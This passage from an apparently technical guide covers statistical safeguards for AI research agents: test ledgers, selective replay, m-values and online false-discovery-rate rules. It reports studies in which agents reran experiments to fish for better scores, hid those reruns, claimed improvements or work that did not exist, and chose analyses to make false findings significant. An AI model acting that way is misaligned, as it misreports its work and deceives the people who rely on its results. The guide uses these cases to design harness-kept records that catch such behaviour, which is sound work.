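The ledger should record everything the agent runs, but not every entry should count against the error budget. Counting too many lowers the significance levels for later tests, which makes real improvements harder to detect. A workable rule is to count a test whenever a good result could have led to promotion, regardless of the actual result.

| Event | Does it use the error budget? |
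|---|---|
| Completed run with a poor score | Yes |
| Early look at a run | Yes, if a good early score could count as a success; no, if the agent can only use it to give up, since the run itself already counts |
| Crash before any score exists | No, provided the agent repeats the same experiment unchanged |
| Crash or cancellation after the agent has seen a score | Yes |
| Rerun with a new random seed | Yes, unless the original plan included several seeds and the analysis uses them all |
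| Tuning on separate data | No, only the final test on the evaluation set |
| Tuning on the evaluation set | Yes, for each setting |
| Idea dropped before any run | No |
| Idea dropped after a disappointing first result on the evaluation set | Yes |

Crashes need the most care. A power failure is equally likely during a good run or a bad one, so losing the run gives no advantage. But a training run may also crash because the change made it unstable, and that is a result. An agent may also stop a run that is going badly and describe it as a technical failure. The pipeline should waive the charge only if its own logs show that no score existed and that the cause was unrelated to the change.

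An agent tuning a new method may try 20 learning rates, report the best and count this as one idea, but it should record 20 tests in the ledger. Analysing one run in several ways also creates multiple tests, this time within a single dataset. Statisticians call this specification search.

### What a ledger entry contains

The harness, the program that launches the agent's experiments and returns their results, should write the first part of each entry before the run starts:

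- the family that the test belongs to, and any earlier entry that it repeats or modifies
- the null hypothesis, the metric and the direction that counts as an improvement
- the exact versions of the new code, the data and the program that serves as the baseline
- the random seeds, the planned amount of data and the rule for stopping
- the analysis that will produce the p-value, and the test level

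After the run, the harness adds the exit status, the location of the raw output, both scores with their uncertainty, the p-value and the decision.

Writing the plan first gives an agent's experiment the main protection of a Registered Report. If a run disappears, its entry remains without a result, and the pipeline can treat the run as a failure. If the harness also deducts the test level from the budget when the plan is written, the agent cannot get that amount back by abandoning the run.

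*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes protecting the plan itself by registering a hash of each proposal's parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. Since any later edit produces a different fingerprint, nobody can rewrite the hypothesis to fit the result without leaving evidence. For the same reason, the harness should correct mistakes by adding a new entry, never by changing an old one.

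### Why the harness should keep the ledger

An agent could record all its own tests with almost no extra work. But an agent trying to get a good score has the same incentive to leave out failures as a researcher trying to get published.

The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. The best of ten noisy scores, for example, is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Fable 5 claimed an improvement,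 although its method had produced none.

Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Whatever the agent intended, a harness that logged every launch would have recorded a series of near-copies of one experiment in the ledger.

Two models on one task are a small sample. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems, nearly all proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The instructions listed every grading condition, including that each number in the paper must match a log. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, some for more than one reason. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its own code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.

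The record-keeping was even worse, with inadequate required files or records in 128 of the 135 submissions. The agents had to submit files such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each random seed and a record of attempted work. Together, these come close to a test ledger.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke a single condition. This strictness does not explain most of the failures, because six of the nine agents had no passing papers even when the check allowed a paper to break one condition in ten. GPT-6 Astra, the AI model that judged the papers, was also one of the agents and did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. The large differences between agents suggest that better models may keep more honest records, but a pipeline's designer cannot assume this.

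In one failure described in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 overlooked missing experiments, with no obvious attempt to deceive. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program that checked for completeness against the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete while four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews. A check against plans registered by the harness would have found the missing experiments.

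Some agents report their failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed expected the agent to manipulate its analysis or select favourable results, but the researchers found the opposite when they read the agents' code and raw model calls.

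The largest experiment so far is also fairly encouraging. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by alphaXiv, MIT and other institutions in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, a far lower share than in Sterling's journals or even the Registered Reports. The comparison is rough because the agents worked on very different topics from the human researchers, but it suggests that changing what agents get credit for can do a lot to keep negative results from going unreported.

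The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. But the ledger covers only the numbers that an agent chose to report, so an auditor can use it to catch an invented score but not to find the 19 failed runs behind a genuine one. To find those, the auditor has to start from the complete list of runs and check what happened to each.

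Maier also describes records that agents damaged or misread. One submission to the agents' own journal included a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Other agents got thousands of errors from rate limits on model calls and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A protected ledger with an exit status for every run would make both problems easier to catch.

Checking such a ledger works best when the checker can run the code. In the agents' journal, referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the weakness. When an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*,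 Fujimura (2026) built this step into a smaller system, where a reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

A designer can also test the ledger by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that took 50 research claims from each of three agents and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. The same auditor tried to identify the altered claims from each agent's records. To test for missing failures in a similar way, a designer could delete some runs from a copy of the ledger and check whether an auditor notices.

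A complete ledger can also keep an agent from repeating old mistakes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that agents built on similar models are likely to have the same ideas and explore the same dead ends unless they share negative results. But in controlled trials that Maier describes, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. It may be better to show agents what others have tried and ruled out, without a ranking.

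An agent that reads about a failed test also needs to know how much the failure proves. Of 552 abstracts with null results in the 936-agent study, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. A small test can easily miss a real improvement. If an entry gives a measured gain of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 2 points either way, a later agent can see that the idea might still add two points and deserves a larger test. If the entry only lists the test as "failed", the agent would probably drop the idea.

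## Getting valid evidence when the agent chooses the analysis

An error budget works only if the p-values are valid. If useless changes pass ten times as often as they should, online Bonferroni with a total budget of 0.05 allows an expected 0.5 false discoveries instead of 0.05. The problem would not be visible in the budget's records.

A p-value can be biased because the test is wrong for the data, or because the agent picked a suitable test after seeing the data.

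### When the test itself is wrong

A case study in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* tests five ways to improve a weak wine classifier. The original harness used a t-test on cross-validation scores. Cross-validation splits the data into parts called folds and scores each fold with a model trained on the others. Three changes had p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even a strict online procedure. A permutation test on separate held-out data for each change gave p-values from 0.125 to 1, and none passed. Feature scaling, one of the three changes that passed with the t-test, does help on this dataset, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the t-test suggested.

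The t-test treated 30 scores as independent measurements, although the models being scored had trained on mostly the same examples. Such scores tend to be too high or too low together, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. A correlation of only 0.1 among 30 scores makes the true standard error about twice the estimated one. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level then has a false positive rate of about one third.

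A null-calibration experiment measures a test's false positive rate by running the test many times on models that do not differ and counting how often it finds a significant difference. At a significance level of 0.05, the rate was 4.9% for the permutation test over 4,000 trials and 37% for the cross-validated t-test.

The paired permutation test works as follows:

1. For each held-out example, subtract the new model's loss from the old model's loss.
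2. Add up the differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and add them up again. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of all these totals, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

If the two models are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the original total should look like any of the others. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, but only for examples that neither model has trained on and that played no part in choosing the change.

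The test also compares two particular trained models. Two training runs of identical code can produce models that differ slightly, and a large enough held-out set will detect the difference. Showing that a code change helps therefore also requires several training runs of each version.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) illustrates the other problem with an example. A researcher asks an agent whether a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent looks at the data and considers two populations, teenagers and adults. A test of either population would be valid if the agent had chosen that population before looking. Instead, it reports the result for teenagers if their employment seems to have changed more than adults' did.

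Suppose that the minimum wage has no effect, the two tests are independent, and the agent reports whichever has the smaller p-value. If the p-value for teenagers is p, the agent reports it with probability 1 − p, the chance that the one for adults is larger. Among the teenage results that the agent reports, the share with a p-value at or below u is therefore not u but

2u − u².

At a level of 0.05 this is 9.75%, almost twice the intended error rate.

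The agent may have looked at a table of averages, seen a larger change among teenagers, and tested only them instead of running both tests. The test ledger would then contain one properly recorded test. An unreported experiment leaves a trace in the harness's logs, but a choice the agent makes while reading a table may leave none.

Real analyses offer many more choices. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, when it was measured, which participants to include and the details of the regression.

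| Agent | Reports led by a result with p ≤ 0.05 | Median number of tests the agent counted | Significant reports with the agent's own correction | Significant reports that gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 96% | 10% |

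All of these findings were false. The analyses Luna had chosen came out significant only 4% to 6% of the time on new data with no effect, so the tests were sound and the false positives came from the choice of analysis.

Artificial data might have encouraged unusual behaviour, so the researchers repeated the experiment with Luna on data from three published economics studies. They shuffled or invented the treatment so that it had no effect. Luna still reported a significant result for 97% of the datasets.

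### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

As the table shows, most of the agents corrected for the many tests they had run. But none gave the corrected p-value as its main result, and few mentioned it at the start of their reports. A pipeline that reads only the main result would miss the correction.

Even a prominent correction would not have made the results valid. Sol listed 26 analyses of data from a 1994 study of fast-food restaurants by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. It then used Holm's correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, which multiplied its smallest p-value by 26, from 0.027 to 0.70. But 26 was only the number of analyses Sol happened to run on this dataset. On random subsamples of the same restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194.

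The correction is valid only if the family is fixed in advance and contains every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. Gunsilius and colleagues found 129 different reported analyses across the reruns, so Sol's list of 38 was too short. Correcting for even those 38 would have raised the p-value to 1.

Inconsistent corrections also cause real effects to be missed. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 reports and made no correction in the other nine. Only 30 of the 49 effects remained significant. A correction based on how selectively Sol chose that analysis would have kept 39 significant.

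### Selective replay

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They define the selection multiplier as

λ(p) = P(agent chooses the analysis, given that its p-value is at most p) / P(agent chooses the analysis).

The corrected p-value is p × λ(p). If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum-wage example, the agent reports the result for teenagers half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when their p-value is at most 0.05. λ(0.05) is therefore 0.975/0.5 = 1.95, which turns a p-value of 0.05 into 0.0975, the error rate calculated above.

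For a real agent, the two probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value p and states its model and null hypothesis. The harness keeps the code.
2. The harness draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. It puts the subsamples with a p-value at or below p in one group, the tail, and the rest in another, the body.
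3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each. Every copy chooses its own analysis and then judges whether it matches the original.
4. If the share of matches is a₁ in the tail and a₀ in the body, the corrected p-value is p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

The subsamples contain no repeated rows, because an agent may notice duplicates and behave differently. In early trials, agents even noticed that the data description gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain it.

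In one application, Luna received survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for the "most compelling finding". It reported that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. Luna had tested six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate, although it described the search as a "breadth check". In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 tail subsamples but only 32 of 500 body subsamples. This gave a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.03. The finding was still significant at the 0.05 level, but the evidence was much weaker than Luna had reported.

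The correction was far larger on the simulated datasets with no effects, where the median multiplier was 19 among the analyses for which the researchers could estimate one. Replay reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

The method depends on several assumptions, some of them demanding for a research agent:

- The prompt and the rest of the agent's starting context must not depend on the data. An agent that has worked on a dataset for days carries notes about it, and if the replays start with those notes, they cannot undo choices the agent made earlier.
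- The agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise a match. Since most of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* did not match their own code, a different model should check both.
- The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method does not cover time series.
- The agent must return to the same analysis often enough to measure. For 19 of the 99 zero-effect datasets, no replay did, so the method gave no estimate and treated the finding as not significant.
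- The agent must be at least as selective on small subsamples as on the full data. This can fail if a pattern that attracts the agent among 2,000 people disappears among 200, and more replays do not help.

The guarantee is also approximate, and the approximation improves as the dataset grows. The simulations tested it at a level of 0.05, but an online procedure often uses levels a hundred times lower, where small errors in the approximation matter more.

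Replay also takes a lot of computation. The simulations used up to 640 replays for each finding, and in some experiments choosing an analysis took the agent 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code. Even 3,000 replays did not settle Luna's result on the fast-food data. Its p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, but the upper limit of the estimate was 0.052, which is above 0.05. At 240 replays per finding, a run of 700 experiments would need 168,000 replays, so replay is better suited to a few important findings from data that nobody can collect again.

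### How easily a prompt steers the result

Users can also steer an agent towards the conclusion they want, even without asking for it directly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They assigned each belief to 20 agents and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to the results of earlier rounds, and then reported one of the 100.

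On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had studied the same data. Human researchers with opposing views differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much a one-point rise in the immigrant share changes support for welfare. The agents reproduced 72% of that gap. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link to welfare support.

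The agents got nearly identical results in the first round. They then explored different kinds of analysis, and each tended to end up reporting a result that fit its assigned belief. For example, when the first estimates were slightly negative, an anti-immigration agent treated them as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls.

Ordinary review caught little of this. An AI reviewer from a different company found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). At least two of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 analyses in a sample (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of each chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could judge whether it was defensible but couldn't tell why the agent had chosen it. The human experts also agreed only modestly with one another.

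Newer models seem to resist this kind of steering. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts. They found much the same gap with Sonnet 4.6, but no agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. The 72% therefore comes from an older model and may not apply to current ones.

Other studies also found that agents resist mild pressure. Miao and colleagues cite a February 2026 study by Asher and colleagues in which slanted wording changed agents' results only modestly, although explicit instructions could make them inflate their estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same immigration question 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces welfare support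 changed some of their methods but hardly changed their average estimates.

An open request for confirmation had a much larger effect on one of the agents. When the prompt asked for the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Its estimates changed far less, with the share that were significantly negative rising from 19% to 26%. Usually it had left out the criterion for support rather than relaxed a stated one. Twelve of the 20 plans had no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared it supported. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from three to five.

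A model that avoids biased analysis in one task may not avoid it in another. On the fast-food data, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most striking result in 97% of replays, and its selection multiplier was almost exactly 1. But it reported false but significant findings in 74% of the zero-effect simulations. Luna ignored its assigned political beliefs, yet nearly always found something "compelling" when asked to.

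A research agent tasked with lowering a loss or finding an improvement is always under some pressure to produce a favourable result. The simulations in which agents were asked for a compelling finding are therefore a better guide to its behaviour than the experiments with assigned beliefs.

### What an m-value adds

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that a reasonable researcher might have run. If t is the reported result, the m-value (short for multiverse value) is

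m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t).

A p-value measures how often new data, analyzed the same way, would give such an extreme result if there were no effect. An m-value instead measures how often a different analysis of the same data would give such a result. If the reported analysis was a random draw from the reasonable ones, its m-value is below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

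A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap estimates how much results vary with the choice of analysis. It has agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the data many times, records every analysis they try, and removes those that fail an AI review. For a question about immigration, 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses remained, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of their Z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a strong negative effect to a significant positive one.

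Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. Among those with a significant p-value, 40% did. One team's result had a Z-score of −12.2, which corresponds to a p-value of practically zero, so sampling noise could not explain it. But its m-value was 0.03, meaning that few other reasonable analyses of the same data came close to that result.

An m-value cannot replace a p-value in an error budget, because it does not limit the chance of a discovery when the null hypothesis is true. Luna's finding for the think tank had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, yet replay showed that Luna was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant, so even a common analysis can be chosen because of its result. An unusual analysis can also be the best one, for instance if it is the only one that handles a flaw in the data correctly.

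The m-value also depends on which agents are included. Adding agents with an extreme belief produces more extreme analyses, which can make a previously unusual result look ordinary. The m-value is most useful as a warning before the pipeline promotes a finding. A low m-value means that the finding depends on particular analysis choices, which the agent should then have to justify.

### Limiting the choice in advance

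It is usually easier to prevent a biased choice than to correct for one. The simplest way is to hold the agent to the plan in its ledger entry, as long as the harness recorded that plan before the agent could see the evaluation data. This suits an agent that improves a program, since the same metric and test can apply to every change. The plan must include the rule that turns the numbers into a decision, because Claude Code's conclusions shifted most where such a rule was missing. Ideally, the harness applies the rule itself.

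If one analysis is too restrictive, the plan can list several. With a fixed list of eight, the agent can report any of them as long as the harness multiplies the reported p-value by eight. This Bonferroni correction is valid however the agent chooses, because the list does not depend on the data.

The harness should also run the test, so that the agent cannot replace a permutation test with one that gives a more favorable result. The designer still has to choose a valid test. The faulty t-test in the wine example was part of the harness, and it would have produced the same false confidence every time. The designer should set the baseline too, since almost any change looks good against a deliberately weak one.

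Sample splitting gives the agent more freedom. The agent explores one part of the data freely and commits to an analysis, which the harness then runs on the other part. If the agent could not read the held-out part, that part had no influence on the choice of analysis, so the p-value is valid. Once the agent sees the result, though, it may use it to choose the next analysis, so a test of that analysis on the same held-out data no longer has this guarantee.

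Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test. If a planned test on all the data would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the data would detect it about 51% of the time. If the full test would detect an effect 99% of the time, the test on half the data would detect it about 86% of the time. When Gunsilius and colleagues simulated effects of these sizes, selective replay detected them 49.5% and 87.9% of the time, using 240 replays for each finding. A simple split would have done about as well with almost no extra computing, if the agent had picked a suitable outcome from its half of the data.

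Giving every hypothesis its own held-out data requires even more data, because each of 100 hypotheses would get only 1% of the pool. It works well when data are plentiful. In a second case study in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, each of five changes had about 720 held-out examples, and the permutation test detected all three real improvements without flagging either of the two useless changes. An agent that can easily generate new examples has a large advantage with this method over one that studies a fixed survey.

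When an agent uses a language model to measure something, for example by labelling texts, it can also tune the prompt until the labels support its claim. New data offer limited protection, since the same prompt may bias the labels there as well. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can tune the prompt to it. The researcher uses current models to settle the whole procedure, publishes it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model to appear.

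They tried this with 11 prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. In one task, the models looked for AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, before such reviews were a realistic possibility. In the other, they judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, where the second day should be chosen half the time. Whenever a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the researchers checked whether it did so on the next. The false effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. In a preregistered test on a model released afterwards, it disappeared for six of seven set-ups.

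The calorie result is weaker evidence than it looks. It used 100 pairs of days and counted a score of 53% or more as a false effect. A model that guesses at random reaches that score about 31% of the time. A successor that also guesses would fail to repeat the effect 69% of the time, close to the rate Thomas and colleagues found. The peer reviews avoid this problem because the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero.

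Even so, about a quarter of the false effects remained after the change of model, so the method does not provide a p-value that can be used in an error budget without further checks. Waiting for a new model release would also delay an agent that tests ideas every few minutes. The protocol makes more sense for a claim that is about to be published, alongside a labelled sample to measure how often the new model's labels are wrong.

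## Setting each threshold from past results with alpha-investing and LORD

Once the p-values are valid, the pipeline must still choose a test level for each one. The simplest method uses only the test's position in the run, while alpha-investing and the LORD rules also use the record of earlier discoveries.

### Alpha-spending

The online version of Bonferroni, with levels that halve after each test, is one example of alpha-spending. The designer chooses a target α, such as 0.05, and a spending sequence γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on, whose terms are nonnegative and add up to at most one. Test number t has the level

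α_t = α × γ(t).

Like Bonferroni's correction, this keeps the FWER at or below α. The table shows the levels that three sequences give at α = 0.05.

| Spending sequence γ(t) | Test 1 | Test 10 | Test 100 | Test 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^t | 0.025 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 6/(π²t²) | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.00000006 |
| 0.0772 × log(max(t, 2)) / (t × e^√(log t)) | 0.0027 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.000003 |

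The third sequence comes from Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, and is a common default for the LORD rules. It starts low but shrinks slowly. Its first 700 terms add up to only about 0.29, so a run that ends after 700 tests leaves most of the budget unused. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, suggest that a designer who knows the maximum number of tests rescale the sequence to add up to one over those tests. For 700 tests, this makes every level about 3.5 times as high.

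Robertson and colleagues simulated runs of 1,000 tests in which the real effects averaged three standard errors. Alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects, whether they made up 1% or 90% of the effects tested.

### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, added a reward for each discovery. The pipeline keeps a balance of alpha-wealth, W, and handles each test as follows:

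1. It chooses a level a for which a/(1 − a) is no more than the current wealth.
2. If the test fails, it subtracts a/(1 − a) from the wealth.
3. If the test produces a discovery, it subtracts nothing and adds a fixed reward, usually equal to the target α.

Suppose the target is 0.05 and the agent starts with a wealth of 0.0475. It tests its first idea at a level of 0.02 and makes no discovery, so its wealth falls by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, to 0.0271. It tests the next idea at 0.01 and makes a discovery, so its wealth rises by 0.05 to 0.0771, which is more than it started with. If the second test had also made no discovery, the wealth would have fallen to about 0.0170.

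The designer can choose almost any rule for setting the levels. Foster and Stine proposed one that divides the current wealth by one plus the number of tests since the last discovery, counting the current test. The first test after a discovery therefore uses half the wealth as its level, and the next uses a third of what remains. This rule works well when real effects come in clusters, as they might when an agent tries several variants of a successful change.

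High levels are risky, though, because the wealth lost on a failed test grows steeply with the level. A failure at level 0.05 loses slightly more than one reward. A failure at 0.5 loses 1, which is 20 rewards, and a failure at 0.9 loses 9. In Javanmard and Montanari's simulations, alpha-investing lost power for this reason when many effects were real. Its wealth and levels rose with each discovery until the levels approached 1, and testing could then effectively stop.

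### Why alpha-investing limits false discoveries

The charge of a/(1 − a) may look arbitrary, but it is exactly what the proof needs. As before, R is the number of discoveries so far and V is the number of false ones. The proof follows the quantity

S = α × (R + η) − V − W,

where η is a small constant. The first term is the number of false discoveries that the target permits. S is what remains of this allowance after subtracting the false discoveries already made and the wealth still available for testing.

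At the start, R and V are zero, so S is not negative as long as the initial wealth is at most α × η. One test can then change S in four ways:

| Tested change | Result | Change in S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Discovery | −1 | At most a |
| Useless | Failure | +a/(1 − a) | At least 1 − a |
| Real improvement | Discovery | 0 | Any |
| Real improvement | Failure | +a/(1 − a) | Any |

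A false discovery adds α to the permitted number and α to the wealth, which cancel out, and adds 1 to V. For a useless change, the average change in S is therefore at least

−a + (1 − a) × a/(1 − a) = 0.

With this charge, testing a useless change is at worst a fair bet, and S never falls on average. Mathematicians call such a process a submartingale. (If it neither rises nor falls on average, it is a martingale.) Since S starts at zero or above, its expected value stays there. The wealth is never negative either, so

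E[V] ≤ α × (E[R] + η).

The marginal FDR, defined with η added to the denominator, is therefore at most α. The proof also accounts for false discoveries bringing the same reward as real ones, since the pipeline has no way to distinguish them when it adds the reward.

The starting wealth of 0.0475 in the example comes from choosing η = 0.95. If no effect is real, every discovery is false, and the inequality becomes E[V] ≤ 0.05 × (E[V] + 0.95), so E[V] ≤ 0.05. The chance of making any false discovery is therefore at most 5%.

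The argument requires that each test's level depend only on earlier decisions, that the wealth never fall below zero, and that each p-value be valid given the earlier decisions. The last condition means that a useless change passes with probability no greater than its level, whatever has happened so far. Testing each change on fresh held-out data satisfies this condition, even if the agent uses earlier results to choose its next idea.

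Foster and Stine introduced the marginal FDR because they found it difficult to prove control of the FDR, according to *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020). The FDR is the average of V/R, the number of false discoveries divided by the number of all discoveries, and R depends partly on the results of tests that follow a false discovery. Checking that each test is a fair bet when it takes place is therefore not enough to prove FDR control.

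### Separating the charge from the level

Alpha-investing ties the charge for a test to its level. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, separated the two. In their version, every test costs an amount φ, whatever the result, and a discovery pays a reward ψ. The wealth after test t is

W(t) = W(t − 1) − φ + ψ if the test produces a discovery, and W(t − 1) − φ otherwise.

The charge cannot exceed the current wealth, and the reward has two upper limits:

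ψ ≤ φ + b and ψ ≤ φ/α_t + b − 1,

where b is a constant that the designer sets. Both limits come from repeating the calculation for S. The first keeps S from falling on average when the tested effect is real, and the second does the same when it is not.

In alpha-investing, φ is α_t/(1 − α_t) and the two limits are equal, so the largest permitted reward refunds the charge and adds b. A designer can instead set φ equal to α_t, which makes the largest reward b, with no refund. This lowers the charge for a test at level 0.5 from 1 to 0.5, but the charge is no longer refunded when the test succeeds. The LORD rules use this simpler accounting.

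The extra freedom can also increase power. Aharoni and Rosset showed that in common situations a designer can find the level and reward that maximize the expected reward for a given charge, and that the resulting procedure is more powerful than alpha-investing. They still proved control of only the marginal FDR.

### LOND

The first rules with a proof of online FDR control came from Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*. LOND, which stands for "levels based on number of discoveries", multiplies each alpha-spending level by one plus the number of discoveries so far:

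α_t = α × γ(t) × (R(t − 1) + 1).

To see why the FDR is at most α, suppose test t produces a false discovery. This adds 1/R to the false share at the end of the run, where R is the final number of discoveries. R is at least R(t − 1) + 1, because it includes the earlier discoveries and test t itself, so the false discovery adds at most 1/(R(t − 1) + 1). It occurs with probability at most α × γ(t) × (R(t − 1) + 1), so its expected contribution is at most α × γ(t). The FDR is the sum of these expected contributions over all the tests, which is at most α.

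This proof only requires each p-value to be valid given the number of earlier discoveries. LOND's drawback is that γ(t) keeps shrinking as the run goes on. Ten discoveries make the next level 11 times higher than under alpha-spending, but by test 700 the alpha-spending level is so low that this may not help much.

### LORD

LORD, which stands for "levels based on recent discovery", instead restarts the spending sequence after each discovery. In the 2015 version, the first test after a discovery has the level α × γ(1), the second α × γ(2), and so on until the next discovery. An agent's 5,000th test can therefore have the same level as its first. With a suitable spending sequence, the number of discoveries grows in proportion to the number of tests if a constant share of the agent's ideas work. However, the guarantee was weaker than LOND's. Javanmard and Montanari proved control of the marginal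 FDR at all times, but control of the FDR only at the times of discoveries.

Restarting the sequence also throws away whatever remained of the previous reward. Their 2016 paper fixed this in a version called LORD 2. If τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the discoveries made before test t, its level is

α_t = w₀ × γ(t) + b₀ × [γ(t − τ₁) + γ(t − τ₂) + …].

The first term allocates the initial wealth w₀. Each discovery adds a reward of b₀, which the rule spreads over later tests using a separate copy of the sequence, while older rewards continue to contribute to the threshold.

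Javanmard and Montanari proved that LORD 2 controls the FDR if w₀ + b₀ ≤ α and the p-values are independent. With w₀ and b₀ both at 0.025, the bound on the FDR approaches 2.5% in a run with many discoveries, so half of the permitted error goes unused. Under this limit, a smaller w₀ allows larger rewards but lowers the levels before the first discovery. They also simulated LORD 3, which multiplies the spending sequence by the total wealth held at the last discovery, with w₀ = 0.005 and b₀ = 0.045. LORD 3 controlled the FDR in these simulations, but their theorem does not cover it.

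### LORD++ and the idea behind the LORD rules

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, removed the need for this choice. They proved that only the first reward has to be smaller than α. Their rule, LORD++, sets the level at

α_t = w₀ × γ(t) + (α − w₀) × γ(t − τ₁) + α × [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …].

With w₀ at 0.025, every discovery after the first adds 0.05 to the alpha-wealth, instead of the 0.025 it adds in LORD 2. The test levels are never lower than those of LORD 2, and the guarantee is the same.

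Ramdas and colleagues also found a simpler way to understand these rules. At every point in the run, LORD 2 and LORD++ satisfy

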